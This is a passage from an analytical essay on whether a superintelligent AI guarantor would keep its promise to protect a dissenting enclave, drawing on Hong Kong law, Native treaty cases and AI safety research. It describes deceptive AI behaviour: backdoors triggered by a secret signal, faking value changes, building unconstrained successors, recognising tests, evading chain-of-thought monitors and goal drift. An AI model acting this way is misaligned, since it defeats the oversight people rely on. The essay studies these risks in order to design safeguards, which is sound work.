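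A stronger party can also openly reserve, in law, the power to interpret its own promise. In 1990 China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), enacted the *Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region*, which took effect when Britain returned the territory in 1997. Article 2 authorises Hong Kong to exercise a high degree of autonomy, with independent courts that have the power of final adjudication.

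Article 158, reproduced in HKU Libraries' *Textual History*, gives the power to interpret the Basic Law to the NPC's Standing Committee, a smaller body that acts for the legislature between its full sessions. Hong Kong's courts may interpret the law when they decide cases. But if a case depends on the meaning of a provision about the central government's responsibilities or its relationship with Hong Kong, the courts must ask the Standing Committee for an interpretation before giving a final judgment. They must follow that interpretation, but their earlier judgments still stand.

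The Basic Law makes amendment harder than interpretation. Under Article 159, only the full NPC can amend it, and no amendment may contravene China's established basic policies on Hong Kong. Article 158 puts no such limit on interpretations. *Interpretation of the Basic Law*, an undated note that appears to come from British officials, records that Britain pressed China to add such a limit. China replied that this was unnecessary because the law's purpose, as set out in the preamble, was to carry out those policies, and no interpretation could go beyond that purpose.

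The Standing Committee first used its power in 1999. That January, Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal had ruled on which mainland children of permanent residents could live in the city. According to a later account in the South China Morning Post, the court included adult children if either parent had permanent residence, and held that they didn't need a mainland exit permit. The government's Hong Kong Yearbook gives an estimate of 1.6 million newly eligible people and describes the burdens their arrival would have placed on the community as "unbearable". Hong Kong's chief executive, with the support of a majority in the Legislative Council, asked the Standing Committee for an interpretation.

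The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (1999) adopted an interpretation of the Basic Law on 26 June that left the law's wording unchanged. According to a Hong Kong Legislative Council paper, a child now qualified for the right of abode only if at least one parent had already met the residence conditions when the child was born. Claimants also needed an exit permit. South China Morning Post's *NPC Lays Down the Law* reported that more than 1.4 million people had lost the right of abode.

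The Standing Committee said that the court should have consulted it first and had missed the true legislative intent. Jiang, a law professor at Peking University, defends the committee's first three interpretations as a skilful use of established methods, including close attention to the text and to the lawmakers' original intention. He says the committee and the court differed mainly over how to establish that intention. *Basic Laws of Hong Kong and Macau* (2019) argues that the committee illegally amended the law while claiming to interpret it. The critics' case is stronger because the committee cited an opinion that a preparatory committee adopted in 1996 as evidence of what the lawmakers had meant in 1990.

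The 2016 interpretation concerned Article 104, which requires legislators to swear allegiance to Hong Kong as a region of China. Two newly elected legislators who favoured independence had altered their oaths in protest. While a Hong Kong court was considering their case, the Standing Committee declared that legislators must take the oath sincerely, solemnly and in full, and that anyone who deliberately failed to do so would lose their seat and could not retake it. The court removed the two legislators eight days later, and the judge said he would have reached the same result without the interpretation. In 2017 the court removed four more legislators for oaths they had taken before the interpretation.

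Supporters said the committee had only spelled out what any oath of allegiance involves. Critics, including the Hong Kong Bar Association, thought the committee did not need to step in while a court was dealing with the matter. They also objected that the committee had added detailed new rules and that the courts had applied them to past conduct.

These were reinterpretations only if the Standing Committee replaced the law's original meaning rather than finding it. No body in Hong Kong had the authority to decide whether it had. The Court of Final Appeal acknowledged in *Ng Ka Ling And Another v The Director Of Immigration* that its power to interpret the Basic Law came from the committee's authorisation.

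### American treaties with Native nations

American courts have a rule of interpretation that favours the weaker party. In *Jones v. Meehan* (1899), the Supreme Court held that courts must read treaties with Native nations as the Native signatories would naturally have understood them, not by the words' technical legal meaning. The United States had written the treaties in its own language and supplied the translators.

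A treaty guaranteed the Yakama people the right to fish at their usual places in common with other citizens. Two settlers later acquired land beside the Columbia River and tried to keep the Yakama off it. On a narrow reading, the Yakama had only the same rights as other citizens, who had to stay off private land. In *United States v. Winans* (1905), the Supreme Court considered what the Yakama had thought they were keeping and ruled that they could cross the land to fish.

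The founders could ask for a similar rule, under which the AI reads "harm" and "leaving" as they understood the words. The AI would need to be good at working out what people mean. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that language models' judgements about ordinary meaning were not robust and matched people's answers only moderately at best. A superintelligence should do this far better, but it still couldn't find an answer to a question the founders had never considered.

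A generous rule of interpretation also gives no protection if the stronger party can set the promise aside. In the Treaty of Medicine Lodge of 1867, the United States promised the Kiowa and Comanche that nobody could take any of their shared reservation without the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men. In 1900 Congress opened about two million acres to settlers anyway. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued, arguing that the government's negotiators had used deception and collected too few signatures.

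The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). It held that Congress had full authority over tribal property and could override a treaty. It presumed that Congress had acted in good faith and declined to examine the claims of fraud. It reasoned that a binding requirement of consent could leave Congress unable to act for the tribes in an emergency. It also described the forced sale as a mere change in the form in which the tribes' property was invested, which made the Kiowa's loss of their land count as a way of looking after their property. The Court abandoned the automatic presumption of good faith in 1980, when it upheld compensation for the Sioux for the loss of the Black Hills.

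*McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) had the opposite outcome. Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, argued that Oklahoma had no power to try him for crimes on land that treaties had reserved for the Creek Nation in the 1830s. The Supreme Court agreed, five to four. Congress had broken many promises to the Creeks and divided up their land, but it had never clearly said it was ending the reservation, and the Court refused to infer that it had done so just because people had acted that way for a century.

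The four dissenting judges thought this ignored the evidence. Around the time Oklahoma became a state in 1907, Congress abolished the Creek courts and stripped the Creek government of most of its powers. The dissenters thought these laws, and how everyone had understood them, showed that Congress meant to end the reservation. They also warned of disruption across a region that included most of Tulsa. Both sides accepted that Congress could still end the reservation if it said so clearly. In 2022 the Court narrowed the effect of *McGirt* by allowing Oklahoma to prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservation land.

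The enclave would be worse off than either Hong Kong or the Creek Nation in one respect, because the same AI would make the promise, interpret it and enforce it, and would have nothing to lose by changing its meaning. In *McGirt*, judges outside Congress interpreted its promises, and Oklahoma's officials obeyed the ruling even though they disliked it. The Standing Committee could overrule Hong Kong's courts, but the courts could publish their own interpretation for people to compare with the Committee's, and China stood to lose trade and investment if it alarmed people abroad.

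The enclave might be better off in another respect. Judges and historians have to rely on records kept mostly by the other side to work out what Native signatories understood. An AI could store thousands of hours of recordings in which the founders explain what they meant and answer hypothetical cases, and check each new reading against those recordings.

Mistakes would also be harder to undo. The Supreme Court did not confirm that the Creek Nation's reservation still existed until 113 years after Oklahoma became a state, but the Nation had survived to benefit from the ruling. If the AI had moved the residents into a simulation because it misread "person", there might be nobody left to give the enclave back to.

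## Fixing the meaning of the guarantee inside the AI

Recordings of the founders would help settle what they meant, but someone has to watch them and decide. An *interpreter* is the person, panel or AI copy that decides what the guarantee means in a disputed case. If the interpreter is the AI that has carried out the verdict for the last few centuries, its reading of the guarantee may have drifted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that an interpreter be stored at the beginning and restarted for hard cases.

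### A judge in storage

The proposal concerns AI-run institutions in general, so applying it to an enclave is an extension. It starts from the fact that writing preserves very little of what its authors think. For example, nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought of technologies invented long after they died. Before the handover, an AI could spend years talking with the founders about the purpose of the guarantee and about hundreds of borderline cases. The builders could then save a complete copy of the AI, which could later answer questions about what the founders would have thought.

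Keeping that copy free of errors is the easy part. Suppose each stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping between one check and the next. If a computer keeps three copies of the bit and takes the majority value, the chance of an error falls to about 0.03%. With nine copies, it is about one in 80 million. Storing the copies in different places keeps a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

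When a dispute arises, the AI starts a fresh copy of the saved interpreter. The interpreter has not been running in the intervening centuries, so it has had no chance to drift. It also knows nothing about the present, so somebody has to brief it, and the briefing can mislead it. The remedy is again to start several copies and brief each one differently. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest letting some copies advise on how to brief the others. The copies can then discuss the case and, if necessary, vote.

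**Example – The frozen residents**

*This case is invented.*

Two hundred years after the founding, 300 residents with incurable illnesses have had themselves frozen in the hope of a later cure. Their shares of the enclave's power come to 3 megawatts, which could run 150,000 digital minds at 20 watts each. The founders never discussed freezing, so the AI has to work out whether these residents are still "persons" under the guarantee.

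The AI starts five copies of the interpreter. One begins with the biology of freezing, another with the residents' letters to their families, a third with the founders' recorded views on people in comas, and a fourth with the digital minds. The fifth chooses its own questions. Four copies conclude that the residents are still persons, and the one that began with the digital minds disagrees, so the AI leaves the 3 megawatts alone.

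### What a majority vote can correct

Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of misreading a case, and the copies make their mistakes independently. A majority of five goes wrong only if at least three copies do:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856, or 0.86%.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that all the copies share a flaw that makes them misread the case. The chance of a wrong majority becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00856, or about 5.8%.

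| Number of copies | Wrong majority if mistakes are independent | Wrong majority with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.1% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

The risk never falls below 5%, however many copies vote, because copies of one interpreter have the same blind spots no matter how differently the AI briefs them. Voting protects stored bits well because a fault in one disk seldom affects another. Separately built AIs would probably share fewer flaws than copies do.

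The founders could also favour the residents by letting the AI remove a protection only if all five copies agree. If the copies make mistakes independently, they would then wrongly remove a protection once in 100,000 cases, although a shared flaw could still make them all wrong together. But when a protection should be removed, at least one copy would wrongly object 41% of the time. That trade-off seems good when the dispute is about 3 megawatts, but it is much worse if parents who beat their child argue that the guarantee keeps rescuers out.

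Anyone who controls the briefings or decides which cases go to the interpreter could use this system against the dissenters. If the AI had assumed that frozen people were dead, no copy would have voted. The founders could ask for the right to start the interpreter themselves and give it their own account of the facts, but after the handover the AI could ignore the interpreter's answer.

### Keeping the working systems close to the original

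The systems that act on the interpreter's rulings can drift too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting them often to a state that the institution has thoroughly tested. A system that balances the enclave's electricity supply could return to that state every night, since it needs little memory of the day before. Frequent resets also make testing easier, because testers only have to consider short periods of experience.

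Research and long negotiations need more memory, so better-informed systems could do this work while supervised by copies of themselves that know less. Suppose an AI spends ten years designing a new power station for the enclave. Its supervisor might read only the final plan and check that nobody will freeze while the old station is shut. The supervisor couldn't judge every choice in the plan, but it could stop a disaster, and it would have seen few of the arguments that might have changed the designer's values.

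This works best when the supervisors are about as capable as the systems they supervise. Finnveden and colleagues have roughly human-level AIs in mind, but a guarantor that runs most of the reachable universe might be far more capable than an interpreter from the founding. They suggest improving AIs in small steps, with several testers and extra computing power to check each slightly stronger system.

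A disloyal system could still wait for a signal that its testers cannot produce. One possible signal is the factors of a certain enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. The system would pass every test and turn against the enclave only after someone showed it the factors. Tools for reading an AI's internal computations might reveal such a plan. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for transparency could eventually build AIs it can read well enough.

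They also warn that resetting human minds in this way would raise severe ethical problems, and that AIs may have interests that matter morally. An AI whose verdict favours digital minds might see starting an interpreter, asking it one question and deleting it as a kind of killing, and stop doing it for the interpreter's sake. The builders could reduce this risk by having the AI pause each interpreter instead of deleting it or, if they can, by designing interpreters that such treatment doesn't harm.

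### One interpreter or many

A guarantor spread over many star systems could let each part keep its own understanding of the guarantee, or make every part follow one central interpreter. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution with complicated goals would probably prefer a central interpreter, as far as communication delays allowed. The institution could then devote a lot of resources to getting each ruling right. The other parts would need only a fairly accurate idea of what the interpreter would say and a wish to act on it, which is easier to check than a full set of values. A part that met an unfamiliar case could also ask for a ruling instead of acting on its own slightly wrong understanding.

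A central interpreter can make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose there are 20 enclaves, and any given interpreter has a 5% chance of misreading the word "persons". If each enclave has its own interpreter and the mistakes are independent, on average one enclave will lose its protection, and the chance that all 20 do is negligible. With one central interpreter, there is a 5% chance that all 20 lose it together. Anyone who corrupted the central interpreter before the handover would also control what happens to every enclave. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several central interpreters, who settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling.

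Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a later version of the design. A dominant power writes a constitution, trains an AI to understand and aim to enforce it, and gives the AI the means to do so. The power also stores copies of the AI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places. The reloaded original settles disputes and checks that later AIs still adhere to their original goals as they learn and change.

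Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle what the US Constitution means, and treating their views as decisive. But the two men disagreed about its meaning while they were alive. In 1791, two years after the Constitution took effect, Madison argued that it gave Congress no power to create a national bank, and Hamilton argued that it did. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed a law creating one. The answer would therefore depend on which man people asked and, for Madison, on whether his ghost held his views from 1791 or from 1816.

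Whoever chooses which AI to store, and when, can therefore settle many disputes in advance. If the builders want the verdict to prevail, they could store an interpreter that already reads "harm" narrowly, and every later check would preserve that reading. Dissenters could protect themselves by helping to educate the interpreter and by seeing how it rules on several hundred test cases before anyone stores it.

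### Why a powerful AI might keep its goals

An interpreter is useless to the dissenters if the AI that holds the power no longer wants to obey it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their goals from modification, which gives a reason to expect an AI's aims to last. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published transcript of his talk on the paper, he imagined a book-loving AI that lets an arsonist give it the goal of burning books. That result would be terrible by the AI's present standards, so it has a strong reason to guard its goals.

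The argument helps the dissenters only if the guarantee is one of those goals. If the AI's goal is to carry out the verdict and the guarantee is only an obstacle, the AI has the same reason to protect the verdict from the guarantee. Omohundro expected an AI to treat barriers to changing itself as problems to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion against altering its own code, it might build another agent to do the work. An AI forbidden to break the guarantee might likewise build a successor that was free to break it. The prohibition therefore has to cover whatever the AI creates.

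Omohundro also described exceptions, including one he credited to Carl Shulman. An AI in a conflict may gain by adding a desire for revenge to its goals and letting its rivals see the change, because they will then be afraid to attack it. Before the handover, an AI could similarly make itself care about the guarantee to win the dissenters' support. If the change were real, the AI would not want to undo it later. But faking the change would serve its old goals even better, so the dissenters would have to be able to tell a real change from a fake one.

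*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an agent that can rewrite its goals will leave them unchanged. The answer depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Suppose the AI is considering deleting the guarantee from its goals. If it keeps the guarantee, the future is worth 100 by its present goals. If it deletes the guarantee, it will later seize the enclave, and that future is worth 40 by its present goals and 130 by its new ones.

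| How the AI evaluates the future | Value of keeping the guarantee | Value of deleting it | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever goals it will have at the time | 100 | 130 | Deletes it |
| By its present goals, assuming that its behaviour will stay the same | 100 | 100 | May delete it for a trivial reason, such as saving storage |
| By its present goals, foreseeing how its behaviour will change | 100 | 40 | Keeps it |

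Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent both foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current goals. In their example, a chess-playing AI finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its goal of winning with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens. An AI that judges the future by its future goals would make the replacement and stop trying to win.

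Their proof gives an AI a reason to keep wanting to obey the interpreter only if it already wants to. It also treats a goal as a fixed formula that scores everything the agent does and observes, so it doesn't rule out an AI reinterpreting a goal stated in words. Finnveden and colleagues raise a further difficulty. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions mixed up with the rest of our thinking. If an AI's values are similar, ordinary learning could shift them without the AI deciding to change its goals.

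### Trusting a successor

The AI will probably want to replace itself with better versions, and the guarantee has to survive every replacement. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent's properties *tile* if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them, so the properties persist over time. They don't expect a desirable property to tile alone, because everything that helps to preserve it has to last too. Each new version of the AI would therefore also have to be willing to consult the interpreter and brief it honestly.

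In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for an agent that acts only on proof. They found a difficulty that they called the Löbian obstacle:

1. The agent acts only if it can prove that an action is safe, which here means that the action does not break the guarantee.
2. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will be cleverer, so the agent can't check all of its actions in advance.
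3. The agent therefore tries to prove that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
4. If both use the same system of proof, the agent is trying to prove that its own system is trustworthy.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, gets in the way. If a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this about every statement could prove anything, including falsehoods.

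The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system of proof, but that successor can approve only one that uses a still weaker system, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed ways around this problem, each with drawbacks.

Despite this obstacle, an AI might still be able to trust its successors. It could rely on probabilities, much as people trust their colleagues without a proof. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that certain agents would never strictly prefer to modify themselves. One proof assumes that an agent's results depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks, and that its separate decisions fit together well. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent trusts itself only by assuming, without justification, that its decisions are good.

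The agents in these proofs follow *updateless decision theory*, which means they do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation. In one test case, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An updateless agent pays on heads, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth $45 on average.

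A promise to the dissenters has the same structure if people can foresee whether the AI will keep it, and will support the handover only if they foresee that it will. An updateless AI would then keep its promise to the enclave after the handover, even though doing so no longer benefited the AI.

### How well language models keep to a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how long AI agents keep to a goal by putting four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. One goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The agents then received news articles and emails from people connected with the fund that favored profit instead, but they were never ordered to change their goal. The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal, compared with the share it invests without such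 pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

Under simple instructions to reduce emissions, the agents' scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. When the goal was profit and the messages argued for lower emissions, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Firmer instructions reduced drift in every case. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting.

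In another version, the agents had to pursue a different goal for a while and then return to the original one. The longer they pursued the other goal, the more they drifted. Arike and colleagues count an agent as drifting if it fails to sell the shares it bought while pursuing that other goal. An AI that took over the enclave's hospitals during an epidemic could drift in the same way by never giving them back.

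Newer models do better under pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models largely kept to their goal when they were sent messages urging them to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from its goal, they often continued in the same direction.

A stored interpreter might have the same weakness. If its briefing includes two centuries of decisions by a system that has drifted, it could adopt the drift soon after starting up. It would be safer to give it the facts and the founders' recordings first, and to show it later rulings only after it has reached its own view. These experiments tested goals given to the agents as instructions. Values that come from training may be steadier, but no experiment has run for anywhere near the lengths of time that matter here.

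### Who may change the guarantee

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman proposes rules for interpreting the AI's duties and for changing them. The powers that build the night watchman would settle foreseeable questions in advance. Later questions could go to a group of humans, AIs or both. The AI could also simulate an agreed panel and do what the panel would have decided, or work out a fair bargain between the world's powers in proportion to how much power each has. Changing the AI's duties or retiring it would require a consensus of major powers. Neyman would avoid naming those powers in the rules, because today's major powers may not matter in a hundred years.

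Neyman wrote these rules for a world of rival states, and they would work poorly for an enclave. If power were measured by energy, the dissenters' 10 gigawatts would give them a weight of about 3 in 100 million billion against an AI that controlled the Sun's output. If a panel were simulated, the AI would decide what the panel's members would have said. Requiring a consensus of the major powers protects a country that is one of them, but after the handover the AI might be the only major power left, so it could reach a consensus by itself.

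The founders could instead declare parts of the guarantee unamendable. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amendments that affect the principle of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. But in 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld an amendment that let the state tap people's telephones without telling them and replace court review with review by a body that parliament appoints. The majority read the ban narrowly, while three judges dissented because they thought the amendment violated it. Making a clause unamendable therefore gives still more power to whoever interprets it.

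A rule about amendments also has to cover itself. Suppose any change to the guarantee needs 90% of residents to approve it. If the rule also applies to itself, 90% could vote to lower the threshold to 50%, and half could then abolish the enclave. The legal philosopher Alf Ross thought it logically impossible for a rule to authorise its own replacement by a rule that contradicts it. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), the philosopher Peter Suber replied that legal systems do this anyway, and that a change becomes law if people accept it as law.

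In a human state, judges, officials and citizens decide whether to accept a vote. In the enclave, the AI's decision would settle the matter, since it alone enforces the rules. It could accept a doubtful vote or reject a fair one.

Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which players change the rules as they play. Its most important rules start out immutable, and players must agree unanimously to make one mutable before they can amend it. The founders could copy this two-stage process and require several years between the stages. A temporary majority, or a local ruler who had frightened people into voting, would then have to keep control throughout those years to complete a change.

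The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a time limit on the guarantor. In a 2012 article, he described an "AI Nanny", somewhat more intelligent than humans, that would watch over the world and hold back dangerous technology until people understood it better. It would have a strong inhibition against changing its goals, but would stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it was misinterpreting those goals. Within 200 years, it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI.

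An expiry date limits how long drift can accumulate. If the yearly risk of failure is one in a thousand, the guarantee has an 82% chance of lasting 200 years. But the danger may only move to the day a new AI takes over, because the new AI never promised the dissenters anything. Anyone who wanted the enclave's power could spend the 200 years trying to influence the successor's design. The founders would need a rule that the old AI may give up control only to a successor that accepts the guarantee, and the old AI would then have to decide whether to trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

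Goertzel would also have the AI Nanny avoid actions that a strong majority of humanity would oppose if they knew about them beforehand. This gives little protection to one million dissenters in a world of eight billion people, because the majority might not care what happened to them.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

The more securely the founders fix the guarantee, the longer any mistake in it will last. In 1861, shortly before the American Civil War, Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. If the 1861 amendment had been ratified and an incorruptible AI had enforced it, slavery might have lasted as long as the AI.

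The founders of an enclave could make serious mistakes too. They might allow parents to deny their children medical treatment, or use a definition of "persons" that leaves out digital minds and so permit residents to torture them. Even a simple arithmetical error could do harm. If the guarantee fixes the total power at 10 gigawatts and the population doubles, each resident's share falls by half, to 5 kilowatts.

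Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every kind of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Dissenters have good reason not to endorse reflection by the AI, since the AI might conclude that the enclave should end. The remaining option is to allow only changes that the residents decide on.

Requiring every resident to agree would make it practically impossible to correct the guarantee. Even if each had only a one-in-100,000 chance of refusing a sensible change, the chance that all one million would accept it would be about 0.005%. A 90% threshold is more workable, but it lets the majority take protections away from people who came to the enclave because they didn't want others to decide for them.

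The enclave could divide when its residents disagree. If 95% voted for a change, the other 50,000 people could keep the old guarantee and take their 500 megawatts to a new enclave. The majority could then correct a mistake without forcing anyone to accept the correction. But the mistake might survive in the new enclave, and the small children and digital minds most likely to suffer from it would have had no vote.

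## What dissenters could check before and after the handover

Dissenters could have a carefully worded guarantee, a stored interpreter and a sensible rule for amendments and still not know whether the AI would respect them. A *faithful* AI is one that will keep the guarantee as the founders understood it. Its promise is reliable, but it isn't credible until the dissenters have good evidence that the AI is faithful, and an unfaithful AI would try to supply the same evidence.

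People can judge one another's promises partly because roughly the same things tempt them all, and partly because few people can keep up a lie for years in front of many witnesses. A superintelligence might have motives that no human has felt, and it could be very good at predicting what would reassure its audience. After the handover, the dissenters' news of the outside world may also come through the AI. They therefore need to do most of their checking while humans can still refuse the handover.

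People can't know that they refuse the verdict until they know what it is, and the AI may not reach it until after the handover. Somebody would have to check on behalf of people who don't yet know that they will dissent. Religious communities and environmentalists who already expect to refuse could volunteer, though they might not look for the faults that matter most to everyone else.

### An agreed text and open training

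Neyman proposes two checks for his peacekeeping AI in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. The major powers would first agree on a text setting out the AI's duties, like the specifications that AI companies write for their models. They would then need enough access to confirm that the builders had trained the AI on that text and had not given it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular signal sets off. Neyman doesn't know if this is too much to expect, but he thinks the powers might get about half of it and mostly trust the process.

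Publishing the text would take little effort, and it would stop the builders from quietly dropping a clause the day before the handover. Open training would let inspectors see whether the builders had rewarded the AI for pursuing some other aim. Both checks mainly test the builders' honesty. But training doesn't always produce the values developers intend, so honest builders could work openly and still produce an AI that cared nothing for the enclave.

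Neyman's major powers are also in a stronger position than the dissenters. The United States and China have their own laboratories to examine the AI, and either could refuse to take part. One million dissenters would probably have to borrow experts and computers, perhaps from a government that wanted the handover soon. They would be safer with inspectors they chose themselves, who were free to publish whatever they found.

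### How much a passed test should reassure anyone

Suppose the dissenters start out 90% confident that the AI is faithful. They give it a simulated chance to take an enclave's electricity without anyone finding out, and it leaves the electricity alone. If a faithful AI always passes this test and an unfaithful one passes with probability p, their confidence after a pass should be

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × p).

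| What the AI passes | Chance that an unfaithful AI would pass | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One weak test | 80% | 91.8% |
| Ten weak tests, if it might slip up on any of them | 10.7% | 98.8% |
| Ten weak tests, if recognising one means recognising all | 80% | 91.8% |
| One strong test | 1% | 99.9% |
| One strong test, with a 10% chance that the test is worthless | 10.9% | 98.8% |

The chance that the AI is unfaithful is about one in twelve after it passes the weak test and about one in a thousand after it passes the strong test. Repeating the weak test helps only if an unfaithful AI might pass it one time and fail it another. An AI that can recognize a simulated enclave will probably recognize it all ten times.

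The last row may be the most realistic. Nobody has examined an unfaithful superintelligence, so any value of p is a guess. If there is a 10% chance that the test is worthless because every unfaithful AI would pass it, making the test stricter hardly helps. Even if a working test caught every unfaithful AI, the dissenters' confidence would rise only to 98.9%. They would gain more from finding out whether the test works, for example by trying it on weaker AIs that researchers had deliberately made unfaithful.

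A failed test can be ambiguous too. Suppose a faithful AI fails 5% of the time through misunderstanding and an unfaithful one fails 20% of the time. If dissenters are 90% confident that the AI is faithful, one failure lowers their confidence to about 69%. Builders in a hurry could point out that the AI is still probably faithful.

How confident dissenters need to be that an AI will be faithful depends on the alternative. If they thought this AI was 92% likely to be faithful, and stopping the handover meant that a rival would soon complete another with an AI they thought was only 60% likely to be, they would do better to accept the first AI.

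### Testers who know less than the AI

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss how to test an AI's loyalty. The most obvious way is to simulate important situations and see what the AI does, with extra tests for crises and other high-stakes cases. Their method relies on the assumption that the AI will typically be no more competent than its testers. The testers can then find any flaw that the AI could use to recognise a simulation, so they can build tests that leave it unsure whether it is being tested. If the AI chooses an action because it would do damage, the testers can also recognise the damage.

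Humans testing a superintelligence would have neither advantage. A simulated enclave might look perfect to human engineers but contain a regularity that the AI would notice immediately. The AI might also design a power grid that passed every human review but had a weakness only the AI could exploit. As the gap in ability grows, p approaches 100%, and at 100% a pass would leave the dissenters no more confident than before.

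The gap would never open if people stopped improving AI. If they kept improving it, the small steps that Finnveden and colleagues suggest might keep the gap narrow, but getting from a human-level AI to a superintelligence could take many steps. If it took 20, and an unfaithful system had a 1% chance of slipping through at each, there would be an 18% chance that at least one did. That system could then help to approve its successors.

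Finnveden and colleagues think human-level AIs are enough to keep an institution stable for a very long time, so dissenters might ask for a guarantor that is no more intelligent than its job requires. But such a guarantor could lose control to a more capable AI, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that a dominant institution might have to prohibit all AIs superior to its own. That would rule out the superintelligence that was supposed to reach the verdict, unless people were willing to accept a verdict from a less intelligent AI too.

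### Looking inside the AI

Inspectors would have reason to worry if the AI behaved well in a test but its internal computations showed that it had spent much of its effort working out whether it was being tested. With good enough tools, they might edit its beliefs directly to convince it that nobody was testing it, then see what it did. They could also watch only for changes in its goals, without reading the arguments that caused them, so that those arguments wouldn't change the inspectors' own goals.

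Finnveden and colleagues compare this with studying a person through thousands of digital copies. Testers could talk to some copies when they were stressed and others when they were relaxed, leave some in unfamiliar surroundings for years, and monitor their brain activity for signs of lying. This would be a dreadful way to treat a person, but it would probably reveal a lot. For the dissenters, inspection is the most promising way to reduce p to 1%, since an AI would probably find it harder to disguise its workings than its conduct.

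Inspection works only if the builders make an AI that people can read, and competition may push them to make one that people can't. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looped Transformers in its GPT-6 Astra model. These networks run the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because they expected other companies to copy the technique and extend it until no human could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

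### What checks on current models have found

Today's models write out much of their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer. Developers can read it, or have another model read it, for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this works less well for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

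OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI points out that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that it saw no sign of the model hiding messages in ordinary text. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit models that don't depend on the chain of thought.

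On these findings, Astra is more reliable than Sol but harder to verify. If the monitors that raised the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the measured improvement could come from Astra revealing less. Dissenters could face the same difficulty if each new version of the guarantor behaved better than the last but gave them less evidence of why.

Models are also getting better at noticing tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, published a study of models they had trained not to break rules covertly. Covert rule-breaking fell sharply, but the models also recognised tests more often. Recognising a test made them behave better, so part of the improvement may have come from this recognition. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its Sonnet 5 model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models had. For the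 more capable Mythos 5, Anthropic found significant rates of test awareness, which the model did not always put into words.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports the newest figures, which are for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states checked each conversation in an automated audit for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. Anthropic found strong signs in 43% of the conversations, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how, or how much, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

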